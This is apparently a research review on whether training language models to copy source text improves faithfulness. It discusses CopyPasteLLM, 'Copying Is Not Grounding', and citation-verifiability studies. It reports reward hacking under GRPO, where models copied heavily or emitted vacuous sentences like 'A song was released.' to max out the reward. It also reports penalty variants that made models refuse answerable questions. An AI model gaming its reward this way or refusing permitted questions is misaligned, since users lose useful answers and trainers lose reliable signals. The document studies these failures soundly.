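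The comparison with Context-DPO on FaithEval also gives CopyPasteLLM an advantage, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from that benchmark. Long and colleagues removed those questions from the test, but CopyPasteLLM had still trained on the same kind of question, while Context-DPO had trained on a different benchmark, ConFiQA. Context-DPO had the advantage on ConFiQA, where it beat CopyPasteLLM on all three parts with Llama 3 8B, by 5.3 to 7.5 points. CopyPasteLLM had not trained on ConFiQA, and it beat every other method that hadn't by 5 to 9 points. This is better evidence than the FaithEval score that the training carries over to other benchmarks.

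Stamping accounts for much of the gain. When Long and colleagues left it out, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell close to that of the untrained model. Training on ordinary answers instead of copying ones also hurt performance, but much of what the model learned was evidently to commit to the option the text supports, which is a different skill from quoting.

The trained model did copy more. Its written-out answers had a median coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5, compared with 0.55 and 2.7 for the plain instruction. But copying more did not guarantee a useful answer. CoCoLex, the decoder that copies more when the model is less confident, had a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, but the expected answer appeared in only 17.9% of its FaithEval responses. Long and colleagues call this blind copying.

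The training seems to help more on questions that experts easily agree on. On medical questions with answers from two experts, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% where the experts had agreed easily, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% where they had to negotiate. Long and colleagues explain that an ambiguous text may have no passage worth copying. Their method also assumes that the text contains the answer.

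### A correlation across six models

The idea for CopyPasteLLM came from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked every unsupported word. It includes answers from six models to the same 839 questions. Long and colleagues found that the models that copied more, as measured by coverage and density, had fewer unsupported words.

The correlation across six models shows little more than that copying and faithfulness go together. The models differ in size, training and typical behavior, and any of these could make a model both quote more and invent less. Part of the correlation is also arithmetic, because people rarely mark a copied word as unsupported. A model that copies more therefore has fewer words that are likely to be marked, even if the words it doesn't copy are no more reliable.

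A year later, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used the human labels in RAGTruth to compare error rates in copied and uncopied sentences. They count a word as copied if it lies in a run of at least five words that also occurs in the supplied text. A sentence is copied if at least half its words are copied, and authored otherwise. Among 131,087 sentences, people had marked errors in 12.2% of the authored ones and 1.9% of the copied ones. The error rate fell steadily as copying increased, from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

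Copied sentences are much safer, so Long and colleagues' premise is right. Pham and colleagues object to what happens when training rewards a model for being safe.

### Why a reward for support pays for copying

The usual faithfulness reward, R, is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported. Suppose an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the checker supports, and s_a the share of the authored ones. Adding up the supported sentences of both kinds gives:

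R = (n_c × s_c + n_a × s_a) / n

Write ρ for the copied share, n_c / n. The authored share is then 1 − ρ, so:

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the support rates of copied and written sentences stay fixed, the reward changes linearly with the amount of copying, and the slope is the difference between the two rates. When copied sentences are more likely to be supported, replacing a written sentence with a copied one raises the reward without making the model better at writing supported sentences.

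In the human labels, s_c is 0.981 and s_a is 0.878, so a model that copies 40% of its sentences gets a reward of 0.919. It can raise the reward to 0.960 either by copying 80% of its sentences or by still copying 40% and cutting the error rate in its own sentences from 12.2% to about 5.3%. Copying more is far easier to learn, because the model only has to repeat text from its input.

The checkers widen the gap further. Pham and colleagues sorted authored sentences by their similarity to the nearest sentence in the text. The reward's checker accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third, so even a model that never copied five words in a row would get a higher reward by staying near the source's wording. Some of that difference is justified, since close paraphrases are wrong less often, but BEGIN showed that older checkers also gave copied runs too much credit.

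### What the training run produced

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight answers. An answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the average of the eight. Training makes every token in an above-average answer more likely and every token in a below-average answer less likely.

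The table gives results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that call for long answers. A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it given only the question, such as "The song was released." Exact match on this test is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words | Copy share | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
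| None | 87.1 | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO, penalty for drifting | 92.3 | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0 | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |

Plain GRPO raised the reward almost to its maximum but made the answers much worse. The copy share almost doubled, the answers shrank from about 74 words to 14, and 81% of them contained no sentence the model had written itself. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without producing the behaviour it was meant to measure.

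Llama 3.1 8B reached a reward of 99.8 while copying less than 5% of its words. Its most frequent sentences after training included "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and its exact match was 0.5%. Copying is therefore only one of the easy ways to get a high reward.

Both penalties limited copying but caused other problems. The penalty for drifting penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities. It held copying at the original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote emptier sentences. The penalty for copying subtracts a multiple of the copy share from the reward, just large enough that a copied sentence earns no more reward than one the model writes itself. The model then declined most questions. Across all the models and question sets that Pham and colleagues tried, 47.2% of the refusals under this penalty were on questions that the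 passages answered at least in part.

DPO, the method behind CopyPasteLLM, did less harm but also increased copying. It raised the copy share to 44.9% even when the pairs favoured only better-supported answers and the two answers in each pair copied about equally. The entailment code also increased copying in T5 in 2021.

### Credit for the model's own sentences

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a copied or empty sentence in a good answer is reinforced as strongly as a careful one. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have raised the probability of 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected, and 75.5% of the supported, informative sentences that the models had written themselves.

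Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it is copied, by the five-word rule.
2. The checker does not accept it from the question alone.
3. The checker finds that the passages support it, with a probability above 0.5.

A sentence that passes every test gets a credit of 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, where p is the checker's probability, and a sentence that fails any test gets 0. The credit is 0.26 at p = 0.6, 0.85 at p = 0.9 and 1 at p = 1, so training favours sentences with a higher p. The program then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight answers and gives each one its own advantage.

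Pham and colleagues illustrate the difference with two answers of three sentences each. Answer 1 has two sound sentences of its own and one copied sentence, so its reward is 1. Answer 2 has two sound sentences and one unsupported sentence, so its reward is 2/3. If the checker is certain about every sound sentence, the advantages are:

| Sentence | GRPO | Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1, each sound sentence | +1 | +0.71 |
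| Answer 1, copied sentence | +1 | −1.41 |
| Answer 2, each sound sentence | −1 | +0.71 |
| Answer 2, unsupported sentence | −1 | −1.41 |

GRPO would reinforce the copied sentence and suppress the two sound sentences in answer 2. It would also reward the model for deleting the unsupported sentence without replacing it, since that alone raises answer 2's reward to 1. With sentence credit, a copied, empty or unsupported sentence always ranks last, and a sound one is reinforced wherever it appears.

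### How well the credit works

Pham and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of questions, three of which the models had not seen in training. These are the averages for Qwen3.5-9B. The sentence reward also scores each sentence separately, but without the tests for copying and emptiness.

| Training | Authored sentences unsupported | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Refusals |
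|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.17 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| GRPO, penalty for drifting | 3.9% | 2.03 | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 0.9% | 1.22 | 6.2% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.16 | 30.9% | 11.8% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.04 | 22.2% | 0.2% |

Across the twenty combinations of model and question set, the credit lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals fell in every combination. Models trained with the sentence reward copied more than the untrained model in every combination, so scoring sentences one by one also requires the copy test.

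The model did not learn to copy just under the limit. After training, 9.2% of its authored sentences were 40% to 50% copied, down from 11.3% before. The copy test only matches strings, so a close paraphrase still counts as authored, but near-copies also became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Most of these error rates come from another language model acting as judge, which counted a sentence as wrong only when it rejected it outright. Human labels show a smaller gain and many more errors. Two annotators, who did not know which model had written each sentence, labelled authored sentences from Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from an online forum where people ask for simple explanations. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after, a drop of about a quarter. The judge had measured a drop of well over a third for the same model and questions.

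Whole answers improved less clearly. Two language models compared answers in pairs and rated the trained and untrained models about equal. The annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, with the rest tied, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But both language models rated every other training method below the untrained model, so matching it while making fewer errors is a respectable result.

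The method rewards supported sentences but never refusals, so the trained models mostly stopped refusing, even when the text could not answer the question. The judge found that 85.4% of the untrained models' 575 refusals were justified because the passages lacked the answer. The trained models answered most of those questions anyway, and the judge usually preferred the refusal. This is a serious fault in grounded conversation. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for justified refusals, but they haven't tested one.

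### Whether copying should be the aim

Both papers find that copied text is safer. Long and colleagues conclude that models should copy more, partly because a copied passage is its own evidence and partly because, in their view, copying teaches a model to trust the text. Pham and colleagues conclude that copying does not show whether a model can support what it writes, so training should not reward it.

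Long and colleagues did not measure how reliable CopyPasteLLM's uncopied sentences are. Pham and colleagues did not test their models on passages that contradict what the model has learned, which is where CopyPasteLLM gained most. The FaithEval scores suggest that the training changed more than wording, because the answers are single letters, which the model cannot copy from the passage. But much of that gain came from stamping, which is unrelated to copying.

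For a system that explains a document in its own words, Pham and colleagues have the stronger case, because their training runs show directly that rewarding support makes models copy, shorten their answers and refuse. Long and colleagues avoided the worst of this by filtering for relevance and fluency, and by training briefly on a fixed set of answers, which gives a model fewer chances to learn that an answer like "A song was released." scores well.

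Plain GRPO produced copying, but the resulting 14-word answers contained the expected information far less often than answers did before training. Pham and colleagues therefore concede too much when they say that, for a system that has to quote, such as one that reads out steps from a repair manual, "plain faithfulness rewards already deliver it". A maintenance engineer needs the right passage, and the reward is the same whichever passage the model copies.

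Most replies from a copy-or-generate decoder mix copied and generated words, and neither approach scores these replies well. For example, if the reply about the film is "it made 279 million dollars in north america last year", seven of its ten words form one copied run, and the passage doesn't mention a year. Authored-Sentence Credit counts this sentence as copied and gives it 0 with or without "last year", so training on that reward cannot teach the model to leave those words out. Adding them lowers copy coverage only from 0.88 to 0.70, and adding two harmless words would lower it just as much. The plain reward can catch the error only if the seven copied words don't lead the checker to miss it. A reward for training a decoder to quote inside its own sentences would have to judge the generated words around each quotation separately.

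## What copied wording costs the person reading it

The human labels in RAGTruth showed that copied sentences contain fewer errors, but readers also want a reply that answers their question and is easy to check. The tests described so far barely measure these qualities. Judges found RefNet's mixed replies far more natural than an extractor's bare quotations, while the fluency of Constrained Hybrid Decoding's masked answers was evaluated only with overlap scores.

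### How readers rate copied answers

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four search engines that write their own answers and cite web pages. They asked each engine 1,450 questions in early 2023 and hired 34 people to rate the answers. The raters scored usefulness from 1 to 5 and judged whether each cited page supported its sentence. They also pasted in the supporting passages, so the researchers could measure how closely the engine's sentences followed them.

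| Engine | Citations that support their sentence | Overlap with the source (BLEU) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 28.6 | 4.62 |

The more accurate an engine's citations were, the less useful raters found its answers (a correlation of −0.96). Engines with more accurate citations also tended to copy more (a correlation of 0.80). Raters liked YouChat best, although its citations fully supported only 11.1% of its sentences.

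Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that a page nearly always supports text copied from it, but that the text may not answer the question. For example, when asked "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?", Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Their explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it because they compare only four engines. The link between copying and accurate citations reverses without Bing Chat, and the usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points.

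In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) deliberately varied the amount of copying. For each of 480 questions, GPT-4 wrote an answer made up mostly of quotations (82% of its words). It then rewrote that answer as a paraphrase, a condensed version that could draw conclusions from the quotations, and a freer version with added information. The researchers also tested plain search snippets and two systems that added citations after writing. Thirty-one people rated the answers and checked their citations.

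Usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the snippets to the freest answers. The researchers must have rescaled the ratings, because a scale of 1 to 3 hardly allows such an increase. Over the same range, the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to half, and people took up to three times as long to check a sentence. Just paraphrasing the quotations raised the checking time by over 40%.

In a sample of 554 quoted answers, 144 fell short of the top rating for usefulness, and the reasons depended on the type of question. On medical questions, 80% of the lower-rated answers were too long. On questions meant for a third-grader, 71.8% were in an unsuitable style, with words such as "bicameral". On questions that required combining facts, 52.5% gave the facts without the conclusion. For example, when asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the system quoted four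 sentences about the films and their directors and left the reader to work out that the answer was no.

Paraphrasing fixed most of the awkward prose but fewer of the weak answers. When a quoted answer fell short on usefulness, the paraphrase got the top rating 65.4% of the time and the condensed version 89.6%. Readers therefore seem to mind a missing conclusion and extra length more than the source's wording. This favours a decoder that generates the conclusion and quotes the evidence for it. However, the raters couldn't always tell whether an answer was correct, and none of the questions came from a conversation.

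A newer comparison by Pham and colleagues points the same way but is harder to interpret. Annotators who didn't know which model wrote each answer preferred the model trained with Authored-Sentence Credit, which discourages copying, over the one trained on the ordinary faithfulness reward with a penalty for drifting, by 28 pairs to 14. The models trained with the drift penalty also tended to refuse more questions, so copying may not explain the preference.

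### Comparing systems that copy equally

If copying raises faithfulness, a new method can score higher just by copying more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) devised a way to separate gains that come from copying from other gains in faithfulness. They used Gigaword, a collection of news sentences paired with headlines, and measured copying by coverage, the share of a headline's words that come from the article. They sorted the training examples into four groups by coverage and trained a separate instance of BART, a pretrained language model, on each group. None of the four models used a special method to improve faithfulness. Three people judged each model's output for 200 articles.

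| Training examples | Coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

The curve through these points shows how faithful a plain model is at each level of copying. A method achieves a real gain only if its result lies above this curve.

For example, loss truncation is a published method that drops training examples the model finds very hard to predict, since many of these contain unsupported content. Ladhak and colleagues' own method, a selector, takes one headline from each of the four models and picks the least copied one that a checker accepts. Loss truncation has a coverage of 79.55%, which is between the third and fourth points, so a straight line between them gives the curve's value there:

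86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) / (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.8

| System | Coverage | Judged faithful | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation is three points more faithful than the selector, but it is slightly below the curve, while the selector is above it. With 200 articles per system, differences this small could be due to chance.

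The Gigaword figures from Ladhak and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that earlier methods became more faithful mainly by copying more. Between the coverage of ordinary BART and that of loss truncation, the curve rises by only 0.6 points, while faithfulness rose by 3.8. The figures do show that loss truncation did no better than sorting the training examples by how much they copy.

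They also found that copying less need not reduce faithfulness. For each article, they used the human judgements to find the most faithful headlines and picked the least copied of these. Faithfulness reached 98.0% at a coverage of only 63.6%. At least one of the four models had usually written a faithful headline, and the difficulty was recognising it.

In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) varied how much the model copied during decoding. Their decoder multiplies a summary's probability by 2^(−n²/h²) for every copied run of n words. With h set to 4, a run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight divides it by 16. They collected human judgements of 10,200 summaries generated at different settings, and measured rewording on a scale from 0 (all copied) to 100.

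At a rewording level of 50, a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles was factually consistent with its source 84.4% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a model trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles with very short summaries. So systems that copy equally can differ greatly in faithfulness. People judging informativeness and coherence preferred the CNN and Daily Mail model's summaries with the copying penalty, but preferred those of the XSum model, which already reworded heavily, without it.

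Dreyer and colleagues also compared older systems, including See and colleagues' pointer-generator, on the CNN and Daily Mail articles. The pointer-generator was consistent 92.5% of the time and BART 91.2%, but BART reworded more, scoring 16.8 to the pointer-generator's 5.5. To account for the difference in rewording, they combined the two scores as (2 × consistency + rewording) / 3, which puts BART ahead, 66.4 to 63.5.

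The weighting poorly suits a system that should report a document. It gives 66.7 to a system that quotes perfectly and rewords nothing, and the same score to one that is wrong 40% of the time with a rewording score of 80. Ladhak and colleagues' curve also allows for rewording, so the selector can rank above loss truncation, which is more faithful. But they base the size of the allowance on how much faithfulness plain models lose when they copy less, rather than on a weight they chose.

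### Exact words that mislead

An exact quotation may not keep its original meaning. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) studied 1,600 summaries that 16 systems assembled from unaltered pieces of 100 news articles. Four annotators found a misleading or unclear passage in 30.3% of the summaries.

A quotation can lose a condition or a negation. For example, a system might quote "reset the pump while the motor is running" when the manual reads "do not reset the pump while the motor is running". There seems to be no separate count of this error. The closest figure is that 10.7% of the summaries contained a sentence or clause cut off from text needed to complete it.

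Worledge and colleagues found far fewer imprecise citations, only three among the 1,383 in their quoted answers. But they used a looser test, counting a citation as precise if its source supported at least one claim in the sentence. The three imprecise citations were all quotations taken out of context, including one that presented an answer option from an exam question as a fact.

A copied pronoun can refer to something different in its new context. An article about Mount Everest explains that most climbers fail to reach the top, that they leave their trash behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to clean up. One summary omitted the sentence about trash, which made it seem that the team was going because climbers fail. Zhang, Wan and Bansal found references whose meaning had changed in 3.9% of summaries and unclear references in 15.4%. In conversation, a copied pronoun can also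 seem to refer to whatever the other speaker just mentioned. If someone asks about *Jaws 2* and the system quotes "it was a huge hit" from a passage about *Jaws*, the reply seems to describe *Jaws 2*.

Joining two true spans can produce a false sentence. Another summary of the Everest article put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to climb the mountain. Only 1.1% of summaries had such a false connection. The system that extracted parts of sentences produced the most of these errors.

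A quotation can also answer a different question from the one the reader asked, as Bing Chat's did. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) comes closest to measuring this. It describes a system that answers questions about computational linguistics papers using only verbatim passages. Of the words its best extractor returned, 65.4% were in passages that people had marked as relevant, and it found 45.4% of the words in those passages.

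The source may be out of date. A system that quotes "open daily from 9" from last year's leaflet is faithful to the leaflet but may give the reader the wrong hours. Worledge and colleagues assumed that their sources were reasonably current, and no one seems to have measured this error for grounded conversation.

In conversation, a system that copies may also claim someone else's experience. In a chat about *Spider-Man* from Holl-E, the dataset Moghe and colleagues built, Speaker 2 replies "I agree, I thoroughly enjoyed 'Spider-Man'", copying a reviewer who had seen the film. That is harmless from a human worker, but a system that learns to produce such lines has not seen any film. Most of Speaker 2's lines in the dataset come from reviews and viewers' comments, so a model trained on it sees many examples of this kind.

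Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, measured how common such claims are in other datasets. They showed people about 900 short exchanges and asked whether a machine could truthfully give the reply. Raters judged that a machine could not truthfully give about 14% of the replies in conversations grounded in Wikipedia, about 20% of those from Reddit, and about half of the character descriptions from PersonaChat. The study didn't include Holl-E, where the proportion is probably higher than for Wikipedia because reviews contain more personal opinion.

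### What would catch each error

| Error | Checking each sentence against the source | Copying longer spans | Showing the reader the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost condition or negation | Yes, if the checker has the full source sentence | Yes, if the condition is in the same sentence | Yes, with the surrounding text |
| Changed pronoun | Often not, because the exact sentence is in the source | Yes, if the span includes what the pronoun refers to | Yes, with the surrounding text |
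| Two spans joined | Yes, if it checks the joined sentence as a whole | Yes, if the span is unbroken | Only if the reader compares both places |
| Answer to another question | No | No | Sometimes, if the topic is visible |
| Outdated source | No | Only if the span includes a date | Only if the reader sees the date and suspects a change |
| Someone else's experience | No, because the review supports it | No, and a longer span may add more of it | Yes, if the reply credits the reviewer |

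Even when these errors were detectable in principle, the automatic checkers of 2022 missed most of them. Zhang, Wan and Bansal tested five automatic measures, and four correlated at 0.17 or less with the human labels. The fifth, which measures similarity of meaning, reached 0.37. The measure they built to detect these errors reached 0.54, but it found only 28 of the 60 summaries with changed references. Current language models would presumably do better.

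Copying longer spans helped. Summaries made of an article's first three sentences had the fewest problems of any system, because those sentences belong together. But length was a common complaint about the quoted answers in Worledge and colleagues' study. The control code for objective voice addresses claims of personal experience more directly, by steering a model away from "I" and "my".

Showing the source helps more when the wording is copied exactly, because the reader only has to check the context. But most readers don't check it. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested, yet their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4.0.

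Citations can also make people trust an answer more than they should. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, and trusted answers less after checking the citations.

The form of the evidence also affects how readily people accept an answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) gave people AI answers, 70% of them correct, along with the full document, retrieved passages or an explanation written by a language model. People given the explanation found it more useful than others found the full document. They also accepted more of the answers and had more trust in the AI that wrote them.

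A conversational system can put the attribution in its reply, as in "one reviewer thoroughly enjoyed it" or "last year's leaflet gives 9 o'clock". The reader then learns whose opinion it is, or how old the information is, without opening the source. The system has to generate the words of the attribution, so those words need checking as well.
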